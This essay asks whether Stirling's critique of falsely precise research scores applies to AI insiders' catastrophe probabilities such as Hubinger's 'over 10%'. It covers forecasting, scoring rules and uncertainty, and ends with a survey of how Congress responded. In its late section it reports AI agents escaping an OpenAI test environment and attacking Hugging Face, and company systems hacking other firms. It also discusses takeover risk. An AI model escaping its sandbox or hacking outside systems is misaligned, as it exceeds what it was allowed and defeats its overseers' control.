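# False Precision in AI Risk: Does Stirling's Critique of Research Scoring Apply to AI Developers' Catastrophe Estimates?

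## What is the dispute, and what do its basic terms mean?

Funders and governments often have to act before they know all the facts, and they often ask experts for a number to guide them. In science funding, the number may be a reviewer's score for a research proposal. In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (2021), the economists Franzoni and Stephan proposed that reviewers rate the value of a project's hoped-for result, say from 0 to 100, and state the probability, from 0 to 1, that the project will achieve it. The score is the product of the two. A result worth 80 with a probability of 0.25 scores 20, which the funder can compare with the scores of rival proposals. In the AI industry, the number is the probability of a disaster. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, put the chance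 of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Andy Stirling is an emeritus professor of science policy at the University of Sussex. He once campaigned for Greenpeace and has served on many national and international advisory bodies, according to the Research on Research Institute's profile *Andy Stirling*. His paper *Against misleading technocratic precision in research evaluation and wider policy* (2023) replies to Franzoni and Stephan and is part of his longer campaign against precise-looking numbers that hide doubt, disagreement and other courses of action.

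The dispute is over whether estimates like Hubinger's mislead policymakers as Stirling says reviewers' scores do. Critics would call the fault false precision, which means stating a quantity more exactly, or with more certainty, than the evidence allows. Politicians have already begun to use these estimates. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reported that the former British minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

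The parallel is imperfect. A reviewer's score feeds into a ranking that affects funding. Hubinger's figure appeared in a social media post and was not tied to any formula or decision, so each reader has to work out what to do with it. It is not obvious in advance whether that makes the figure more or less dangerous than a score.

### Where a probability comes from

A probability may be based on counted cases, a model or one person's belief, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

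A car insurer that has followed 100,000 drivers for a year and seen 5,000 of them crash can estimate the next driver's chance of crashing in a year at about 5%. That estimate is less reliable if the next driver differs much from the earlier ones. Statisticians call the comparison group the reference class, and the choice of group can change the estimate a lot. A 19-year-old, for example, could be compared with all drivers or only with teenage drivers. In *Keep it complex* (*Nature*, 2010), Stirling accepted probabilities of this kind for road and airline safety, but warned that unforeseen possibilities and lumping too many cases together can make them unreliable even there.

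Meteorologists forecast the weather by feeding today's measurements into a simulation of the atmosphere and running it many times with slightly different starting conditions. They can take the share of runs that end in rain as the chance of rain. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives weather and traffic as examples of complex systems where plenty of data makes useful forecasts possible. Models can also estimate the chance of events that hardly anyone has seen. Franzoni and Stephan describe IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that looks for neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Its planners needed the chance that a supermassive object outside the solar system would collapse and send neutrinos through the South Pole, and they calculated it from an equation whose main parameters came from earlier experiments. Meteorologists can spot a bad rain model within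 a week, but a bad model of a rare event can go uncorrected for a very long time.

A subjective probability is a number for how strongly somebody believes something, such as a football fan's 30% chance that Arsenal will win the Champions League. A choice between two tickets shows that the number has a definite meaning. One ticket pays £100 if Arsenal win, and the other pays £100 if a ball drawn at random from a bag of 100 balls, 30 of them red, is red. A fan who really believes the 30% will not care which ticket they get. The fan may draw on league tables and bookmakers' models, but the final step is a personal judgement, and another fan with the same tables may say 15%.

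Hubinger's figure is a personal belief, introduced in the original post with the words "I personally think". A reviewer's probability is usually a belief too, and Franzoni and Stephan acknowledge this by calling their method "subjective expected utility", where "utility" is the economist's word for value. But AI researchers have no past human extinctions to learn from, whereas an experienced reviewer has seen many projects succeed and fail. The reviewer's experience is still skewed, because many failures go unpublished, as Franzoni and Stephan point out.

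### Precision and accuracy

Precision is how finely someone states a quantity, in the number of digits or the narrowness of the range. Accuracy is how close the statement comes to the truth. A traveller who says the next town is "between 1 and 100 kilometres" away is probably accurate, but too imprecise to be useful. An estimate can also be precise but inaccurate, which is harder to spot for a reader who sees only that estimate. Stirling compared 63 studies that put a price on the damage that energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none, yet the results differed by many orders of magnitude, so most of them must have been far from the truth.

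Rounding an estimate does not fix false precision. IceCube's original proposal assumed that the ice would be clear enough for the detector at a depth of around 500 metres. That figure has only one significant digit, but according to Franzoni and Stephan it was wrong by 1,000 metres. It was based partly on a conversation with a professor who expected good clarity below about 150 metres. Someone reading the proposal could not have told from the figure whether anyone had checked the ice at that depth.

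The same holds for probabilities of disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Taken literally, that figure implies that he can tell a one-in-10,000 chance of survival from a one-in-1,000 chance, which would be very hard for anyone. An estimate of "over 10%" requires much less precision because it sets only a minimum. It rules out a one-in-1,000 chance of doom but leaves open everything from 11% to near certainty.

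A catastrophe estimate can still mislead a listener who takes it for a measurement. Inside an AI laboratory, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained, while outsiders compare it with the risk they would tolerate from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But the accident rate for planes is the number of accidents divided by the number of flights, and the AI figure isn't based on any such count. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, gives 10% to 20%, but he told CNN, in remarks that Scribner quotes, that people who offer such numbers are "really just making a wild guess".

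The 10% could still be right, and it is useful because it commits the person who gives it to more than "there is some risk" and gives others a specific claim to dispute. The trouble may start later, when others repeat the number without saying that it is a personal judgement. Gaydio's news report opened with "There is a more than 10% chance" and attributed the estimate to a top safety researcher at the end of the sentence, but dropped the word "personally". In *Illuminating neglected uncertainties*, Stirling worries about "hiding uncertainty behind apparently objective numbers", and a round number can do that as well as a decimal can.

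### How forecasters keep score

If a probability is a belief, a single outcome can almost never show that it was mistaken. Rain on a day given a 10% chance of rain, for example, doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But a forecaster's probabilities can be tested over many forecasts. The forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, events given 70% about seven times in ten, and so on.

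Calibration alone is a low bar. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody when to carry an umbrella. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which turn each probability and its outcome into a mark. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best mark by stating what they actually believe. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 10%:

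- The event does not happen: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01
- The event happens: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

If a forecaster believes 10% and states 10%, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Stating 30% to rouse the audience raises the expected score to 0.13, and stating 0% to calm it raises the score to 0.10. In general, someone who believes *p* and states *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome and is the same whatever *q* is. The second is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one believed, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

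Testing a forecast requires an outcome that everyone can recognise and a date by which to check for it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that many expert predictions had neither. Harford says Tetlock responded by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting for the result.

### Expected loss

To account for both how likely a loss is and how bad it would be, risk analysts multiply its probability by its size and call the product the expected loss. If a house worth £300,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is £300 a year, and an insurer has to charge at least that. Franzoni and Stephan adapted their scoring formula from this tradition but applied it to gains, since research that fails seldom does any damage.

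Extinction would be so large a loss that even a small probability of it gives a large expected loss. About eight billion people are alive, so a 10% chance that all of them die is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a 0.1% chance is still an expected loss of eight million. Some philosophers would also count the generations who would then never be born, which makes the expected loss larger by a factor that nobody agrees on.

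Multiplying value by probability also loses information. The proposal with a value of 80 and a probability of 0.25 scored 20, the same as a certain result worth 20. A funder might have good reasons to prefer either the risky option or the certain one, but the score doesn't show which is risky.

### What counts as doom

AI researchers use "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", to mean a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

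Extinction, the narrowest of these events, means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is broader. A reader's comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, quotes a common definition of existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and adds that permanent disempowerment generally counts. A world in which AI systems hold all the power and people live comfortably under them would therefore be an existential catastrophe, possibly without any deaths. Humanity could recover from lesser catastrophes. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which Tetlock takes part, has AI programs forecast AI-caused disasters of several sizes, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage up to the death of a tenth of the world's population.

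To compare two percentages, readers need to know the deadline and conditions each one assumes, as well as the event. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century, so two people who agree about the risk can give those two answers if neither mentions a deadline. Someone who sees a 50% chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives within ten years, and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives, can truthfully answer 20% or 10%, depending on whether the answer assumes that the AI arrives. A forecast may also assume that governments step in, or that they do nothing.

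Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave two estimates in a 2023 podcast interview. He spoke of "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover", with many or most humans dead, and of perhaps a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level. The estimates are of different things, so they need not conflict. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% in its headline.

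By this standard, Hubinger's statement is better than most. It gives an event, the death of all humans, and a deadline, the next decade, but leaves out the conditions. GDN Online noted that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how later ones might wipe people out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He specified neither an event nor a date, so readers cannot tell whether he is more or less worried than Hubinger.

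Some estimates can be compared once they specify an event and a deadline. Harford reports that the AI programs in Tetlock's project estimated the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so Hubinger, who gives the first event a probability above 10%, must give the second at least as high a probability. His view therefore differs from the programs' estimate by a factor of two or more on how likely the second event is, and clarifying definitions would not remove that difference.

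## What did Stirling object to in the scoring of research proposals?

Franzoni and Stephan designed their scoring method to help ambitious science, which they feared reviewers were holding back. Reviewers who look for weaknesses will find more of them in a project that nobody has tried before, and some evidence suggests that weaknesses count for too much. *Peer review*, a study of mock evaluations, found that a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores better than its strengths did. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers reviewed other empirical work that also suggested a bias against risky research. Discussion may make the bias worse. In an experiment that Franzoni and Stephan cite, harsh scores from colleagues swayed panel members much more than generous ones did.

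Applicants adapt to this by doing some of the work before they apply. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme to work out the shapes of proteins, rarely funded applicants unless they could show that the crystal they needed already existed. Scientists summed up the rule as "no crystal, no grant". Established researchers can pay for this groundwork out of an earlier grant, which newcomers don't have.

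Franzoni and Stephan put part of the blame on loss aversion, the well-documented tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. This tendency is a poor guide in research, where a failed project usually costs the funder the grant and does no further harm.

### How the scoring works

When Franzoni and Stephan were writing, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, asked reviewers to mark proposals from 1 to 9 on five criteria, such as the project's significance and the investigator's quality. Reviewers then gave an overall mark, which was not calculated from the other five. A reviewer who doubted that a project would work could therefore mark it down without considering how valuable success would be.

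Franzoni and Stephan would have the funder, rather than the reviewer, calculate the overall mark. The reviewer describes the main result the project could produce and any likely by-product, then gives each a value and a probability, which the funder multiplies. For an experiment, the reviewer can split the probability into the chance that the phenomenon exists and the chance that the method detects it if it does. If each is 0.5, the probability of success is 0.25, and a result worth 80 scores 20.

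From the same answers, the funder can calculate a standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible results spread around the score. For this project it is 80 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 35. A project certain to produce a result worth 20 would get the same score but have a standard deviation of zero, so the funder can tell which project is riskier. A programme for daring research could rank proposals by score alone, while an ordinary programme could favour those with a smaller standard deviation.

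In the 2022 version of their working paper, the formula for projects with two possible results counts the value of both results again when both occur, so two certain results worth 50 each would score 200 instead of 100. To correct this, the funder only has to multiply each result's value by its probability and add the two products. But a panel that received only the final scores could not have noticed the error.

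Franzoni and Stephan describe the method's advantages as untested hypotheses and ask for experiments to find out whether it selects riskier proposals than the standard approach of funders such as the NIH.

### Where Franzoni and Stephan would stop scoring

Stirling did not think that reviewers could put a probability on everything. In Stirling's example, one proposal uses a known method that has worked in about 20% of cases, and the other is so new that the reviewer can only guess at 20%. If success would be worth the same in both, the proposals get the same score and the same standard deviation, but most people would still rather back the known method.

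The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this preference famous in 1961. In the version Franzoni and Stephan describe, people know that one urn holds equal numbers of red and black marbles. One expert says a second urn holds only red marbles, and another says it holds only black. Someone who trusts the experts equally should put the chance of drawing red at 50% for either urn, so a single probability cannot express the difference between the urns. Yet most people prefer to draw from the urn whose contents they know.

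Franzoni and Stephan call the situation of the guessing reviewer "ambiguity" or "radical uncertainty". They would have reviewers ask themselves how much they know before they score anything, and flag a proposal if no competent reviewer exists. The funder would then choose another way to support it:

- If the value of success is clear but its probability is not, the funder can pay in stages and release more money when the team reaches a milestone.
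- If the team will almost certainly find something but nobody knows what it will be worth, as at some archaeological sites, a small grant can pay for a first look.
- If neither is clear, the funder can give universities a general sum and let researchers explore.

IceCube, the neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, began with an exploratory grant of this kind. In 1988 the US National Science Foundation gave the team $50,000 to study the ice, under a scheme that did not require outside review.

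So Franzoni and Stephan had already conceded part of what a critic might say about guesses that look like measurements, but they consider such cases exceptions and think further research can often supply the missing knowledge. Stirling doubts this. According to a summary of his view in *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, new knowledge often unsettles what people thought they knew.

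IceCube's history supports both sides. Exploratory work led to a working detector, but the team had placed an early instrument too shallow, in ice full of bubbles. They realised that they had the world's most sensitive detector of supernovae, or exploding stars, only when they were looking for a way to rescue the situation. Reviewers could have predicted that a new instrument would lead to something unplanned, but they could hardly have given a value and a probability to a use that nobody had thought of.

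### Stirling's four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Stirling's nine-page reply appeared in the journal *Research Policy*, in the same issue as two other responses. Lane (2023), in *The subjective expected utility approach and a framework for defining project risk*, discussed novelty and feasibility as measures of a project's risk. Heinze (2023), in *The jurisdiction of the subjective expected utility (SEU) approach to risk-taking*, discussed which cases the method should cover. Stirling's title goes further than either, criticizing "misleading technocratic precision" (where "technocratic" refers to rule by experts) in "wider policy" as well as in research evaluation.

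A library index lists the reply under pluralism, technocracy, accountability and the four states into which Stirling has long sorted incomplete knowledge: risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. He explains the reasoning behind these terms in papers and essays published between 2010 and 2026.

The scheme builds on the work of the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurer with long accident records faces risk, while a company launching a product unlike anything on the market faces uncertainty. According to *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, Knight thought people could assess uncertainty with subjective estimates, but he kept these separate from objective measurements.

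Knight's distinction concerns how well people know the probabilities. Stirling also asks how well they know the possibilities, meaning what could happen, what the options are and what would count as a benefit or a harm. The answers to the two questions give four states, here with an example of each:

| | Possibilities well known | Possibilities poorly known or in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well known** | Risk: the number of deaths on a country's roads next year | Ambiguity: whether a city should build for cars or for bicycles |
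| **Probabilities poorly known** | Uncertainty: whether a telescope in the Antarctic ice would work, before anyone had tried | Ignorance: the harm that CFCs would do, when manufacturers first put them in refrigerators |

The CFC example shows why Stirling separates ignorance from uncertainty. An analyst could not have given ozone damage from CFCs even a rough probability before anyone suspected it was possible. Stirling (2014), in *Towards innovation democracy?*, lists CFCs with asbestos, thalidomide and lead in petrol as innovations whose harms people recognised late and at great expense.

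Ambiguity can persist even when everyone knows what will happen. Planners may predict almost exactly how many cars a new road will carry and how many trees builders will cut down for it, but still disagree about whether the road would make the city better off.

Stirling's opponents, Franzoni and Stephan, use "ambiguity" to mean a lack of knowledge, which Stirling would usually call uncertainty or ignorance. Even their example of an archaeological site whose value nobody knows yet is not a clear case of ambiguity in his sense. A funder can learn what is in the ground by digging, but will still have to judge how much a Roman villa matters compared with a cancer drug.

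Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object to the idea that some situations lie beyond probability. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* reports their view that subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes, and that it can represent gaps in knowledge as well as natural variation. Beliefs are coherent in this sense if they obey the rules of probability, which keeps people who act on them from accepting bets that are sure to lose money. Someone whose beliefs break those rules might pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry, spending £1.20 to collect £1.

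However, gamblers with coherent probabilities avoid sure losses equally well whether or not they have studied the sky. Coherence is a test of how beliefs fit together and reveals little about the evidence for them. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* also reports other probability theorists' reply that there may be no firm basis for confidence in any particular set of probabilities. Gamblers without such a basis can protect themselves without settling on one number. For example, they might pay no more than 10p for the rain ticket and refuse to sell it for less than 40p. Funders have less freedom because turning down a proposal is also a decision, so they may have to act as if they had a single number even when they don't.

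### What the energy studies show

Stirling's best evidence that experts mistake uncertainty for risk is the set of 63 energy studies in his 2010 *Nature* article. The studies gave narrow ranges but disagreed so widely that, taken together, they could have supported almost any ranking of the energy technologies.

Suppose, for example, that expert estimates of the damage from nuclear power ran from 0.1p to 10p per unit of electricity, and those for gas from 0.5p to 5p. A supporter of nuclear power could accurately cite studies that put nuclear at 0.1p and gas at 5p, while an opponent could just as accurately cite 10p for nuclear and 0.5p for gas.

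Some of the spread may have causes other than error. A coal plant beside a city harms more people than one on an empty coast, and analysts can reasonably differ over which damages to count and how to price them. But such differences are still a reason to distrust a narrow range, because it doesn't show the reader that another reasonable assumption would have produced a result far outside it.

Precise estimates in other fields may be more reliable than the ones compared here, because putting a price on harm to health and nature is unusually hard. For example, 63 studies of road deaths would probably agree much better. The method is still useful elsewhere, since an estimate's own error range is weak evidence of its reliability until somebody compares the estimate with independent ones of the same thing. Research funders can make this comparison by sending one proposal to several reviewers.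 In *Peer review*, reviewers' judgements of risk were one source of the differences between their scores, which suggests that funders would find similar disagreement.

### Putting several values into one number

In August 2026 Stirling restated his objection in mathematical terms. A scalar is a single number, such as a temperature. A vector, such as wind velocity, has several components, which give it both a size and a direction. He complained that people who study research policy treat excellence, novelty, impact and pace as scalars when they are vectors. For example, saying that a country's research is moving faster doesn't specify where it is going.

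Stirling's complaint fits one part of Franzoni and Stephan's method well. Their reviewers give a single figure for a result's value to science and society, although Franzoni and Stephan acknowledge that the weighting depends partly on "subjective judgments and personal convictions". Suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of success. Project A would be worth 90 to science and 30 to society, and project B would be worth 50 to science and 60 to society.

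| Weighting of value | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Science and society count equally | 30 | 27.5 |
| Society counts twice as much as science | 25 | 28.3 |

Project A wins under one weighting and Project B under the other, though the information about both projects is the same. A panel that saw only the final scores would not know that its decision depended on the weights, and two reviewers who used different weights would appear to disagree about the science.

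Stirling overstates the point when he writes that any body of evidence can always support contrasting actions that are equally justified. If A were worth 90 to science and 70 to society, more than B on both counts, it would beat B under every weighting that treats both as good things. Weights decide the result only when each option is better in some respect, which is common in political disputes but not universal.

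Scoring also covers only the options that somebody has put forward. Stirling jokes that official "road maps" for research typically have only one road. Reviewers can carefully and accurately score 20 proposals for gene-edited crops, but the funder may never consider whether some of the money should go to agroecology, which applies ecological principles to farming. That decision could matter more than any choice among the 20 proposals.

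Stirling has looked to rational choice theory, the mathematical study of consistent decisions, for proof that ambiguity rules out a single right answer. The theorem that he needs is by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few reasonable conditions in every case. The group's ranking must be consistent, and it must put A above B if everybody does. How the group orders A and B must not depend on what people think of C, and no one person may always get their way. A panel of three reviewers shows the difficulty:

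- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle.

Arrow's theorem proves less than Stirling needs. It shows that no method of combining rankings works for every possible set of them, but a panel whose members broadly agree may never have a problem. It also applies only to rankings, whereas Franzoni and Stephan's reviewers give numbers, which a funder can average to order the proposals. Averaging avoids circular rankings, though it assumes that one reviewer's 80 means the same as another's, which is hard to check. Finally, the theorem is about combining preferences, so it gives no reason to think that a factual question, such as whether a detector will work, lacks a right answer.

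When people value different things, somebody has to choose the weights or the voting rule, and evidence about the projects cannot determine that choice. This weaker claim still holds, and it is enough for most of Stirling's purposes.

### Three separate charges

Franzoni and Stephan (2023) answered all three of their respondents in two pages, in *Last word on the discussion regarding the paper*. In the opening paragraph, which Franzoni (2022) also posted as an abstract, they explain that they know Knight's distinction but use "risk" and "uncertainty" as synonyms so that scientists and policymakers from many fields can follow them. That is a fair answer to a complaint about vocabulary, and Ulrich Beck, a sociologist known for his work on risk, also used the words interchangeably. But accessible words don't help a funder tell a measured 20% from a guessed one. Franzoni and Stephan's original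 proposal offers a better defence on that point, and how well it works depends on which of three charges Stirling is making.

One of Stirling's objections in *Towards a more convivial politics of science* is that precise probabilities overstate what anyone knows and hide problems that nobody can solve so neatly. Franzoni and Stephan address much of this objection by excluding proposals that no one can judge from the scoring. They also suggest that a fuller version of the method could ask for a minimum and a maximum as well as a single probability. But they rely on reviewers to recognise their own ignorance, and experts who are wrong about a subject may also be wrong about how well they know it.

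Stirling also objects that the number hides framing and values. This objection can hold even when the probability is perfectly accurate, as the example of projects A and B shows, and it can be made against Franzoni and Stephan's single figure for value. But they can reasonably reply that the NIH's overall mark hides more. A reviewer who gives a project a poor overall mark may think it unlikely to work or not worth doing, and a colleague can't tell which. Scoring value and probability separately at least shows where reviewers disagree. Franzoni and Stephan also point out that anyone who denies that experts can judge research has to distribute the money in some other way, such as by lottery. Stirling's own remedy is to show how the conclusion changes with the assumptions, which keeps the expert judgement but gives the funder more to read.

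Stirling's most political objection is that officials use the number to present a political choice as a technical one. Stirling (2024) argues in *Uncertainty* that strong pressure on decision-makers to justify what they do cuts short debate about the limits of knowledge. *How politics closes down uncertainty* describes similar pressure on academics to offer conveniently simple answers. Franzoni and Stephan say little about this because they discuss how individual reviewers score proposals, not how panels and agencies use the scores.

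Stirling's evidence is also thinnest here. He draws on more than three decades of studying and advising governments, which deserves some weight, but he is reporting his own experience. The energy studies show that a minister could find an expert figure to support almost any policy, but not that ministers chose their policies first and their figures afterwards. In 2026 Stirling went further and suggested that populism is largely a reaction to experts who present their advice as beyond argument. He offers this as an interpretation and gives no data to test it.

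An estimate can be misused in politics without overstating what is known, and vice versa. A country's road death rate rests on good data, but a transport minister could still quote it to shut down an argument about whether cars belong in city centres. A scientist who writes a wild guess to two decimal places in a private notebook overstates what she knows, but no politician can use it to justify a decision.

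The charges therefore need different evidence when the estimate comes from an AI developer. Asking how Hubinger arrived at "over 10%" can show whether the figure overstates what he knows, but not whether Darren Jones, who cited Hubinger's comments in calling for a treaty, used them to start a debate or end one.

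## Which probabilities have AI developers published, and what did lawmakers do with them?

People who build AI have been giving odds on catastrophe for at least 15 years. The table lists nine statements by people who worked at an AI company at the time, oldest first.

| Speaker | Figure | When and where | Event | Deadline | Conditions or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | 2011, online interview | Human extinction | About a year after human-level AI | Assumes human-level AI arrives; he doubted that anyone had a good estimate |
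| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, now at Anthropic | 10–90% | By July 2023 | "Doom", undefined | None | None |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | 2023, podcast | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None | Includes misuse of AI by people and states |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Above zero | February 2024, podcast | Undefined | None | Called the risk worth careful research |
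| Elon Musk, whose companies build the Grok models | 10–20%, later around 20% | March 2024, conference | AI ends humanity | None | Said he probably agreed with Hinton |
| Benjamin Mann, co-founder of Anthropic | 0–10% | July 2025, podcast | An existential or extremely bad outcome | None | None |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Above zero | October 2025, interview | Undefined | None | Called the risk big enough to take seriously |
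| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | None; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | 2026, social media | "Doom", undefined | None | Calls any figure a wild guess |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | Over 10% | September 2026, social media | Death of all humans | The next decade | A personal view |

Only Hubinger gives a specific deadline, and none of the nine describes a method that someone else could repeat. Altman and Hassabis commit to very little by saying "above zero", because most people would say the same about an asteroid strike next year. Leike's range excludes only the extremes, which is a fair way to report that he didn't know.

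### Tracing the figures

Recent news coverage describes Amodei's estimate in less detail than he first did. In 2023 he described the scale of the disaster and said that he was counting misuse and conflict between states as well as AI going wrong by itself. By 2025 the event was described as things going "really, really badly", and Scribner calls it "a catastrophic outcome". The missing detail matters to legislators because a law that stopped terrorists from using AI would lower Amodei's estimate but might hardly change the estimate of someone who worries only about AI escaping human control.

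Amodei's 25% is the top of his earlier range. Someone who saw only the two estimates could conclude either that he had become more worried or that he was quoting the upper end of the same range.

Musk's figure comes from Hinton, who belongs in a separate list because he left Google in 2023 and no longer speaks as a company insider. In June 2024, Hinton told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that his independent impression was above 50%. He lowered it to 10–20% to allow for the opinions of colleagues who worried less. Adjusting a guess this way is sensible, but Musk's and Hinton's matching estimates are not two independent opinions, because Musk deferred to Hinton, who had already deferred to others.

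Geoffrey Irving, another former insider, has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. In October 2026 he gave an estimate of 50%, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Because of that assumption, he could still agree with Hubinger about the next decade.

In a 2023 blog post, Christiano, the OpenAI board member, put the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He was unusually open about how rough this estimate was, warning that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything in between. The 6 in 46% therefore means almost nothing, and quoting the figure without his warning would create a false precision that the post did not have.

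Some people outside the AI companies explain more of how they reached their estimates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023 that his estimate of about 20% drew on two others: a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade, and a chance of more than 50% that AI or its users then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying them gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else, such as humanity surviving the attack. A reader who gives human-level AI only a 20% chance can redo the calculation and get roughly 10%, which isn't possible with Hubinger's "over 10%".

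### From the Hugging Face attack to the Senate bill

On 29 April 2026, months before Hubinger's post, the left-wing independent senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a livestreamed panel on Capitol Hill with four AI experts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), all four agreed that people such as Hinton, whose estimate is 10% to 20%, were not overstating the danger. One of them, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said that the risk of civilisation collapsing was probably much higher than 20%. Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

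Over the summer, lawmakers had more concrete events to discuss. In July, more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment at OpenAI, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their systems had hacked into other companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government that month to help "deliberately pace" AI development.

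Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Amodei in August about Anthropic's own incidents. Amodei replied, and on 2 September Casar's office sent a second letter that called the reply "insufficient" and complained that Anthropic had not released its logs (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

The next day Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The announcement by Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, focuses on the escaped agents and on AI companies' promises to stop if they could not operate safely, and gives no probability of catastrophe.

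Five days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that people building AI believe that "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability.

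Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and added his own figure of over 10%. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He thought that the most senior employees were the most concerned. The three public estimates from Anthropic don't show this pattern, since Mann, a co-founder, gave the lowest, but they are too few to tell whether Marks is right.

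Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. They did not agree on what the action should be:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had already introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to make companies build a "kill switch" into their AI.
- Moran himself asked for "prudent policymaking" and said that the country needs AI to flourish.
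- Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a special committee on AI with members from both parties.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted Congress to hold a special session.

President Donald Trump, by contrast, said on 10 September that he was not concerned, according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who can schedule votes there, planned one on a narrow bill about data centres but gave no sign of wanting broader AI rules.

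Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) named the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody from the big AI companies was due to speak. Tegmark, who had campaigned for years for more caution, said afterwards that concern about AI was at last breaking through in Washington. He told Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, that he wanted an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The meeting was private, so the public can't check whether senators asked Hinton about his 10% to 20% estimate, or whether he told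 them that such numbers are guesses, as he had told CNN the month before.

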